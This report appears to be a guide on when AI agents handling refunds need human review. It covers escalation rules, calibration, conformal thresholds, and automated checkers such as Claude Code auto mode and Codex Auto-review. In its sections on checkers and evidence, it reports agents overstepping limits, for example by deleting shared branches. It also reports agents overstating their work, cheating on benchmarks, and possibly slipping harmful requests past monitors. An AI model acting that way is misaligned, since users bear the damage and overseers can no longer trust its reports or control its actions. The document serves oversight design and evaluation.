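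The cost rule may still select more cases than one person can review. The shop would then want to review the 180 requests with the largest expected savings, but requests arrive throughout the day, so it can't rank them all first. *LEASH* (2026), a system that passes difficult computer tasks from a weak agent to a stronger one, solves this by setting its threshold from past scores. To review 18% of requests, the shop would set its threshold at the score that 18% of past requests exceeded.

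*LEASH* also divides the total between two stages. If the shop sends 10% of requests to a person as soon as they arrive, it should send 8.9% of the remaining 90% once the agent has proposed an action, which is the other 8% of all requests. If these limits leave out many refunds that the cost rule would select, the shop has a good case for hiring another reviewer.

### Estimating the chance that the agent is right

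The cost rule needs a value of p for each refund. To estimate p, the orchestrator can ask a model how confident it is, compare several runs of the same case, or use a predictor trained on past cases.

The simplest method is to ask a model how likely its work is to be correct, but the estimates can be far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks, then asked a second agent running on the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but its true success rate was 35%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. Asking the second agent to look for bugs before estimating reduced the share of failed solutions that it rated at least 70% likely to be correct from 72% to 45%. Stronger models have come out since, but anyone using them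 would need to test their estimates before relying on them.

To measure agreement, the orchestrator runs the same case several times without making the payment and compares the decisions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents running on four models on 200 research questions, ten times each. For three of the models, a single run was right 74–82% of the time. When three runs agreed, the answer was right 87–88% of the time, but they agreed on only 54–62% of the questions. For the fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreement barely improved accuracy. Agreement still identified failures better than stated confidence did in all three models where Mehta compared the two.

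Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, and 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were of this kind. Asking a different model may not help much either. In an exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

A trained predictor learns from cases whose outcomes are known. The shop could start with a simple statistical model that uses the amount, the product, the customer's history and whether there is a photo. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained predictors on the internal states of three open-weight models as they worked. These predictors did better than measures based on the models' visible output, but a shop that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its internal states.

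### Testing the estimates

An estimate is calibrated if the refunds it rates 95% likely to be right turn out to be right about 95% of the time. To test this, the shop can check a random sample of refunds, group them by estimate and count the mistakes in each group. (If it checked only the cases it already sends to reviewers, the sample would be biased.) A test of 1,000 refunds might look like this:

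| Estimated chance of error | Refunds | Mistakes expected | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% (average 0.5%) | 800 | 4 | 12 |
| 1% to 5% (average 4%) | 150 | 6 | 7 |
| Above 5% (average 20%) | 50 | 10 | 9 |

The first group has three times as many mistakes as expected. Reviewing a $190 refund is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.7%. With an estimate of 0.5%, the refund would go through without review, even though the true chance of about 1.5% is high enough to send it to a person.

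Researchers often summarise such a table as a calibration error, the average gap between the estimated and actual rates, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is only one percentage point, despite the problem in the first group. When mistakes are rare, the shop should look at the groups near its own threshold. The Brier score instead averages the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. A 95% estimate adds 0.0025 if the refund is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so the score penalises confident mistakes heavily.

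If the estimates are consistently too high, the shop can rescale them using past outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex and reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases. In a random pair of one successful and one failed solution, the successful one would have the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that gave every refund a 97% chance of being right could be perfectly calibrated and still not help the shop choose which ones to review. By contrast, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases, though too high to treat as a probability.

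Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the outcome of a simulated household task. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it remained much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Predicting which tasks it will fail may be enough for the shop, which mainly needs to know which requests are difficult.

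### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that sets the threshold directly from past outcomes, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to single actions by an agent that operates a phone. For refunds, it would work like this:

1. The shop collects n past refunds, each with a risk score and a known right answer.
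2. It chooses a target, the largest share of requests that may end in a wrong payment without review.
3. It counts the wrong refunds at or below a possible threshold, adds 1, and divides by n + 1.
4. It chooses the highest threshold at which the result is no more than the target. The agent pays refunds up to that score, and a person reviews the rest.

With 2,000 past refunds and a target of 0.5%, the shop can allow nine wrong refunds below the threshold. The calculation adds the next refund to both counts, in case it is wrong, which gives 10 out of 2,001, or just under 0.5%. Adding that refund also limits how strict the target can be. The shop can't guarantee a rate of 0.1% with fewer than 999 past refunds, even if none of them was wrong.

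Feng and colleagues' formula divides the number of harmful autonomous actions by all the actions the agent proposes, including those the system holds back. They describe a 1% target as meaning that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful on average, but the actual share can be higher. If the shop's agent paid 400 of 1,000 proposed refunds without review, five wrong payments would meet the 0.5% target but make up 1.25% of the refunds it paid.

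The method also assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. *CARE* (2026), which uses the method to check medical summaries, states this as the condition for the basic guarantee. A new product, a new kind of fraud or an update to the model could break this assumption. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in cases where the model's own error rate was above the target. With the thresholds applied, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests.

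Even when nothing changes, the guarantee covers only the average. In an example from *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a target of 6.5% allows 18 wrong answers through in 300 past cases. The paper notes that the rate in a particular set of new cases can still be higher.

Kotte also gives a formula for the minimum share of requests that any method must send to review. If the agent gets 5% of requests wrong and the shop wants at most 0.5% of the refunds paid without review to be wrong, it must review at least (0.05 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005), or 4.5%, of requests. With a perfect predictor, that is about 45 requests a day, and a real one would need more.

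An average can also hide a dangerous category. If refunds to new cards are 2% of all requests, the shop could meet its 0.5% target while a quarter of those refunds went to thieves. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found something similar when attackers tried to change the details of agents' tool calls. In one test, a system with a 10% limit had an overall violation rate of 2.9%, but it allowed every attack on the fields that determined where an action went.

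Their remedy is a separate threshold for each type of field, but rare types may have too few cases to support one. Fields holding passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in their calibration data, far too few to guarantee a 1% rate. A fixed rule is better for rare, serious actions, so the shop should review every refund to a new card.

Feng and colleagues' results are mixed. On 150 risky phone tasks, their system scored 85% for intervening at the right moments, compared with 56% for hand-written rules. But its rate of harmful actions was 4.4%, slightly above the 3.6% for the same agent with no safeguard. Hand-written rules should work better for refunds than for phones, because a refund request has named fields, while phone screens can differ from app to app.

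### Leaving the choice to the agent

The shop could instead let the agent decide when it needs a person. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) with 300 database and coding tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task, or made them contradict each other, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated person. With all the facts supplied, four models completed 86–91% of the database tasks. When the models had to notice the gaps and ask, they completed only 5–39%.

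These completion rates make the models look worse than they were, because missing a single gap was enough to fail a task. The share of gaps they asked about is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, asking about 61% of the gaps, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14%. No model asked about more than 37% of the gaps in the coding tasks. Many of the questions were also irrelevant and would have wasted a person's time. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its completion rate.

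DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models make sensible trade-offs when choosing between acting and escalating. They gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a hint and its accuracy. They estimated how accurate the hint had to be before each model would act alone at least half the time. The figure was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models would have needed more than 100%. A business that switched models could therefore find its agent escalating far more or far less often, even with the same instructions.

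When escalating cost a quarter as much as a mistake, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time by default and 87.1% when it was told the costs and had more time to reason. A small model trained to work out the expected cost step by step got almost every choice right, but its accuracy fell to about 84% without the hint. The calculation takes only one line of code, so the shop should have the orchestrator apply the cost rule and let the agent ask for help as an extra protection.

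### Where the cost rule fails

The rule never selects mistakes that look safe. If the agent has misread the returns policy, it may be highly confident about every refund that depends on it. Shaikh identifies these confident mistakes as the main weakness of escalation based on estimated success, because they prevent the handovers that are needed. So the shop has to check some refunds at random, including those with excellent scores.

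Like any limit on single payments, the rule also misses theft split into small amounts. A thief could take $4,500 by making 300 claims of $15, each too small to be worth reviewing, so the orchestrator should apply the rule to running totals as well.

A review is worth more than the formula's estimate when many mistakes share a cause. Suppose a supplier changes its warranty, the agent wrongly refunds 40 customers a day at $60 each, and nobody notices for ten days. The shop loses $24,000. A $1 review on the first morning could have prevented nearly all of that loss, but the formula includes only the $60 from the first refund. This is a good reason to review the first cases of any new kind, even if the agent seems confident.

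Some losses are too large or too uncertain to put into the formula. Suppose an agent renews prescriptions, a review costs $5 and the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes. If a dangerous renewal counts as a $10,000 loss, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1 in 1,600. If it counts as $10 million, the threshold is 1 in 1.6 million. No predictor can reliably tell those two chances apart for a single patient, and people will disagree about what dollar value to give the harm. A company also shouldn't rely on averages when it could not survive a certain loss.

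For such actions, a fixed rule requiring approval makes more sense than a calculation, but it doesn't make reviewers better at spotting danger. A company whose reviewers miss most dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, needs a better check or should not let the agent take the action.

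## Automated checkers that replace part of human review

Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, uses a second model to make most approval decisions. This automated checker stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's 1,053 testers did. Anthropic has published the design and several error rates, so a company considering replacing its own reviewers can estimate what it would gain and lose.

### How auto mode decides

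Most actions never reach the checker. Anthropic describes a series of filters, roughly as follows:

1. The software applies any rules the user has written, and lets through safe tools such as those that read or search files.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. It sends everything else to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
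4. The checker gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is to allow the action, it runs.
5. If the checker flags the action, the same model reads the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

Most actions pass at the fourth step, so the software pays for slow reasoning only on the few that look doubtful.

A user's own rules could let the riskiest commands skip the checker. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program in a common language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. Auto mode therefore ignores such broad rules.

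The checker has to judge both what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on the code. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Under auto mode's rules, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the checker should block the deletion.

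### What the checker reads

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own explanations, because a capable model can write a persuasive case for a bad action, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes the results of tool calls, where a web page or file might contain text written to manipulate a model. (A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.)

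Anthropic also tested the checker with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

Without the results, the checker can't determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since added some facts back. Claude Code now reports to the checker whether a command would destroy unsaved work, according to Anthropic's settings guide, *Choose a permission mode*.

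A shop couldn't copy this design directly, because in Claude Code the person writing the messages is usually the person entitled to give permission. In a refund case, the messages come from the customer, who wants the money and can't authorize the payment. The refund checker would need the shop's policy as its source of permission, with the customer's message marked as a claim. It would also need the order record and the photo, which the orchestrator should supply directly so that the agent can't leave anything out.

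### Delegated work and repeated blocks

When a main agent delegates work to a sub-agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a checker that relies on the user's messages would treat whatever the main agent asked for as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, checks each of its actions, and reviews the whole history when it finishes. If that last review finds a problem, the software attaches a warning to the results. The warning is useful if the result is a report that nobody has acted on yet, but it wouldn't reverse a refund that the sub-agent had already issued.

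When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to a person, and auto mode resumes once that person approves the pending action. A refund agent that starts a new run for every case would rarely reach either limit, so the shop would have to count blocks across cases.

In March, Anthropic's system stopped unattended runs after too many blocked actions. By September, it still blocked the actions but let the agent keep working. When a refund is blocked, the orchestrator should put the case in a person's queue, because otherwise a customer with a good claim might never get an answer.

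Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so a company that turns it on may lose some of those questions along with the approval prompts. The checker enforces restrictions that a user states in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've looked", but it rereads them from the transcript each time. If the transcript is summarized and the summary omits the message, the restriction is lost. Summer Yue's email agent seems to have lost her instruction in a similar way. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule.

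### Misses and false blocks

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | What it measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from staff use | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

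The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false blocks but can never reduce misses. Whether it is worth adding depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose the shop's agent got 5 refunds in 1,000 wrong and the first two rows applied to refunds, which is a large assumption. The first stage alone would stop four or five wrong refunds a day and block about 85 good ones. Both stages together would stop about four wrong refunds a day and block four good ones. Adding the second stage would therefore let through one more wrong refund every two days and avoid about 80 false blocks a day.

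The shop could also send the first stage's flagged cases to a person. That would be about 90 cases a day, or three hours' work, and one in 19 would be wrong, which might be often enough to keep a reviewer attentive. But the reviewer would have to catch 89% of the wrong refunds among them to match the model's second stage.

The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 52 dangerous actions, of which the checker missed about 9. The standard error is the square root of 0.17 × 0.83 / 52, or 5.2 percentage points, so two standard errors either way gives a range of about 7% to 27%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is more precise, with a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

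The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Overreach that people missed may also be harder for the checker to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code. The checker identifies the overwriting as dangerous but treats the request as consent, though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the checker's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

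If a manager writes "look after this customer" on an order, an automated checker might mistake the note for permission to pay a second refund. The shop can prevent some of these mistakes by recording permission in a form that leaves less to interpret, such as a field that lists the order and the most the agent may refund.

### OpenAI's checker for Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option called Auto-review. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and edit certain files but can't reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent needs to act outside it, a second agent approves or denies the request.

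*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The checker approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

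| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without the checker | Safe tools, edits inside the project, actions the user's rules allow | Anything the sandbox or the user's rules allow |
| What the checker reads | User messages and tool calls, with most results removed | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and results |
| What stops repeated attempts | Three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

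*Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, says the checker can also look things up, though it rarely does. Because it receives tool results, it could trace where "job abc123" came from, but it is also exposed to the agent's arguments and to any text the agent has read. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the checker reviews the retry too and can refuse it again.

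In OpenAI's tests, the checker caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. This is not directly comparable with the 83% implied by Anthropic's figure, because Anthropic used real cases and the two sets do not overlap. The checker also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, which OpenAI compared with users' own approvals. That result is reassuring only if the users had been careful, and Trębacz and colleagues list reviewer fatigue among the reasons for building the system.

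They also acknowledge that the checker never examines actions inside the sandbox, and that a model deliberately hiding its aims could write a request that looked harmless. Adversarial testing has revealed ways past both companies' checkers, and both companies have worked to block them.

### A tiered system for medical cases

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges several models like hospital staff. Software reads a medical case, chooses agents with suitable roles, such as nurse, physician or specialist, and places them in up to three tiers. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, the case can go up a tier. The higher tier may refuse the case and send it back with comments. A final agent writes the assessment from all the others' output.

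The system can also request a clinician, and it often did so when its agents were confident. Most requests made with confidence above 90% concerned cases the agents rated as high or critical risk, which is consistent with the cost rule.

Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 62.0% on a test of medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. Removing the first tier reduced safety the most, and putting stronger models there helped. A likely reason is that the higher tiers never examine a case that the first tier wrongly settles. Auto mode's fast stage can also let a mistake through without further review, which is why Anthropic tells it to err towards blocking.

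In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, but it was still wrong in four cases out of ten. The system assesses written cases and doesn't control an agent's tool calls, so the results don't show how well tiers would stop a harmful action.

### Mistakes that the agent and the checker share

A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Auto mode's checker normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, whatever Claude model the agent uses, but in some set-ups it runs on the agent's own model, such as when a company has excluded Sonnet 5. The Codex checker is itself a Codex agent. Models from one company may well miss the same problems, given the earlier finding that GPT models and smaller Claude models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

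The March results are consistent with this. The checker missed 17% of the 52 overreaching actions, which a Claude agent had actually tried to take, compared with 5.7% of the synthetic leaks. A shared blind spot would produce such a gap, but a simpler explanation is that leaks are easier to recognise.

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly pays 50 refunds a day, and the checker catches 80% of the mistakes it wouldn't make itself. If it would make none of the 50, it misses 10. But if 20 of them come from a misreading of the returns policy that the checker shares, it misses those 20 and six of the other 30, so it catches only 48%. If the shop had tested the checker only on invented errors, the shop would still think it caught 80%, so the shop should test it on mistakes the agent has made.

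Using another company's model for the checker may reduce the errors it shares with the agent, but giving the checker different evidence is probably more reliable. For example, if the agent decided from the customer's description, the checker can compare the photo with the product listing, while ordinary code looks up the warranty date. A different model won't help if the agent and the checker read the same outdated policy.

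### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from everyday use is the comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. All the sessions came from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity score was 7 or above, as with deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity it tested.

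The percentages are hard to interpret because they cover only flagged sessions. Manual and auto mode could have the same number of sessions, with serious harm in 10 of each, and the percentages would still differ if the safety systems flagged more sessions in one mode. For example, if they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts look alarming, the shares with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%. There is no sign that this happened, but these percentages can't rule it out.

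Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live systems and verifies each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because the work is more dangerous. On the other hand, auto mode sessions may run longer, which gives them more chances to go wrong.

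A subtler problem is that the grading model may make the same mistakes as the checker. An action counts as unrequested harm only if the user didn't clearly ask for it, and that is the judgment the checker most often gets wrong. If the grading model misjudges consent in the same way, it will count some of the checker's misses as actions the user wanted. Having people grade a random sample from both modes, without knowing which mode each action came from, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

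### Where auto mode is now the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview in March. The feature became available to all users in July and became the default on individual and team plans in August. According to Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan and provider in late September. The current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms that the default applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

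The default has also spread beyond coding. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. In November, Anthropic tightened auto mode for some set-ups, including those that send no usage data. If its servers can't check an action there, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the action by default. Previously, it used a checker built into the program in those cases.

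### How much to hand over

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the realistic alternative to the checker is a person who approves 97% of requests or has switched the prompts off. This argument is strong when the checker is compared with that kind of user, but weaker when it is compared with someone who reads every request. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone that careful, which is consistent with its advice to review high-stakes changes by hand.

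Some customers set a different limit and keep human review for messages to other people. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own code but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These seem good choices, since a sent message can't be recalled and a checker has little basis for predicting how a colleague will take it. About 10% of one Gusto team's sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the checker is useful. The figure shows that the checker is active, but the shop would also want to know how many of those blocks were correct.

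The programmer Simon Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, and he also wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. OpenAI's documentation gives related advice for companies where too many routine actions need review. They should first change the sandbox's limits, using narrow permissions for work they know to be safe, rather than teach the checker to approve noisy requests.

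For refunds, restricted access means hard limits on the payment tool, including the daily cap. A checker can then judge what code can't, such as whether the photo shows the right kettle. Refunds to a new card can still go to a person, just as a Claude Code user can write a rule that forces a prompt even in auto mode. A checker that misses 17% of wrong refunds will still cost the shop some money, but without those limits it could let an unusual claim empty the account.

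## What kinds of evidence show that an agent can act alone

Hard limits and an automated checker reduce how much the shop can lose to bad refunds, but before the shop stops reviewing payments, it still has to find out how often its agent is wrong. The evidence that is easiest to collect is almost worthless for this, and the best evidence can take years to gather.

### The agent's own account

An agent's reports on its own work are not enough to show that it can act alone, because they can overstate its results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models inflated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training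 runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

Agents also overstate how much they have done on ordinary tasks. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared their reports with the logs (*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, 2026). In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. In one security audit described in the accompanying paper, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Fable 5 reported "I read the full service source" after opening 41 of 100 files. It found none of the four planted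 defects.

Sometimes the work is sound but the agent hasn't delivered it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose code passed 225 tests, and which reported "Done" after sending the code to the wrong place. A refund agent could tell a customer that her money is on its way after the payment service has rejected the request. The shop should trust the orchestrator's log and the payment receipt over anything the agent writes. The agent's report is still worth reading for problems the agent admits, such as a photo that wouldn't open.

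### Public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. The public benchmarks closest to refund work are the tau-bench family from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The current version has 375 tasks for an airline, a retailer, a telecom company and a bank, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026). Another model plays the customer.

Leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. The bank tasks, which Tablan and colleagues used, are harder because the agent has to search for the rules itself. The best score on them was 25.5% in March 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, now reports a top score of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. Scores are similar on AutomationBench, a test of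 business workflows, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

These scores can help the shop reject a model, but they can't show that a model is good enough. The shop needs to know whether its agent wrongly pays more than one request in 60, and a benchmark can't measure such a small error rate unless its own answers are nearly perfect. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes corrections to wrong expected answers in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The scores also include failures other than bad payments. Some agents leave out a step, while others do what the customer wanted and then add something nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement.

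The way a tester runs a benchmark can affect the score as much as the model does. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench for one company's model, depending on the interface used. That is almost as much as the best bank score has risen since March. Cheating can distort a score even more. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, describes how METR, an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure reliable.

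### Tests on the shop's own past cases

A benchmark doesn't include the shop's returns policy, its tools or its customers. The proposal for banks by Hsu and colleagues therefore ties each claim of reliability to one deployment, with its particular model version, tools and permissions. It also grades the evidence by who produced it. A bank's compiled records count least, tests in the bank's own environment count more, and the same tests run by an independent assessor count most.

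The shop could take 500 old refund requests, restore each order record to how it looked at the time, and let the agent decide using a payment tool that records each call without sending money. Some of the original employees' decisions were wrong, so instead of grading the agent against them, the shop can have two experienced people decide each case again and discuss any disagreements. The shop should also hide some of the cases from the agent's developers, who might otherwise adjust the instructions until those particular cases pass.

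Old cases have gaps, though. If the agent asks for a photo of the serial number and the employee who handled the case never did, nobody can supply one. Old cases also can't include products that went on sale last week or new kinds of fraud.

Many companies skip this kind of test. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or on trial. Fifteen had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Four of the other five built their tests from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and one had experts write the answers from scratch. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling the cases could take months.

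### Running the same case several times

An agent may get the same case right today and wrong tomorrow because a language model's output varies. The tau-bench benchmarks measure this by counting how many tasks an agent solves in every one of several independent tries. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task on each try has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of solving it eight times in a row.

That calculation assumes that all cases are equally hard. An agent could also average 90% by always getting nine cases in ten right and always failing the tenth. It would then be right eight times in a row on 90% of cases. An average of 90% is compatible with anything between these two figures, so the shop has to repeat the runs to find out which kind of agent it has. Sierra's results on the bank tasks are somewhere in between:

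| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries | All four, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |

Both models did far better over four tries than the prediction in the last column, so they must solve some tasks dependably and others almost never. A company that can tell the two apart can give the agent only the tasks it solves dependably. Newer models are also inconsistent on some work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts.

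This matters for refunds too, because customers can ask again even though the agent decides each request once. If a dishonest claim has a 10% chance of success each time, somebody who sends it eight times has a 57% chance of getting paid.

Running the same cases repeatedly can't replace testing more cases. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tested voice agents on 100 banking calls, cautions that its margins of error describe only the variation between runs on those calls. If the shop ran its agent on 100 old refunds ten times each, it would have 1,000 results covering only 100 customers' problems.

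### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent decides live cases, but its decisions have no effect. The orchestrator sends it a copy of each request as it arrives, along with read-only tools. Employees make the real decisions as usual, without seeing the agent's answers.

Suppose the shop does this for one day, and the agent and the employees make the same decision on 960 of 1,000 requests. A senior colleague judges the 40 disagreements and finds that the employee was right in 18 and the agent in 22. She also checks half of the 960 and finds five where the agent and the employee were both wrong, so there are probably about ten among the 960.

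| | Requests | Agent's errors | Employees' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision, right | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Same decision, wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Employee right, agent wrong | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Agent right, employee wrong | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 1,000 | 28 | 32 |

If the shop had assumed the employees were always right, it would have counted 40 errors against the agent. That count would have included 22 mistakes that the employees had made, and it would have missed ten that the agent and the employees had both made.

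The colleague judging the decisions shouldn't know which ones came from the agent. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which researchers judged agents' attempts at work the researchers had done themselves. The researchers knew that an AI had produced the attempts, which may have made their judgments harsher or more forgiving.

Shadow running uses real, current requests, so it avoids many of the gaps in old cases. But the agent's replies are never sent and its actions are never carried out, so shadow running can't test how customers respond to its replies and questions, what happens when a payment fails, or what thieves do once they learn what the agent will accept.

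### Records of reviewed live actions

Once the agent proposes real refunds and a person approves them, the shop can also see how customers respond. Most companies rely on people's judgment at this stage. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, where they could choose more than one method, 74% used human checking, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and leans towards the researchers' professional networks.

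An agent can have a low correction rate because its reviewer misses mistakes. Suppose the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes will correct 4% of the refunds, while one who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, will correct about 0.7%. The agent looks almost six times better with the worse reviewer. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving agents more autonomy based partly on a low correction rate. It acknowledges this problem and recommends regular checks with planted errors.

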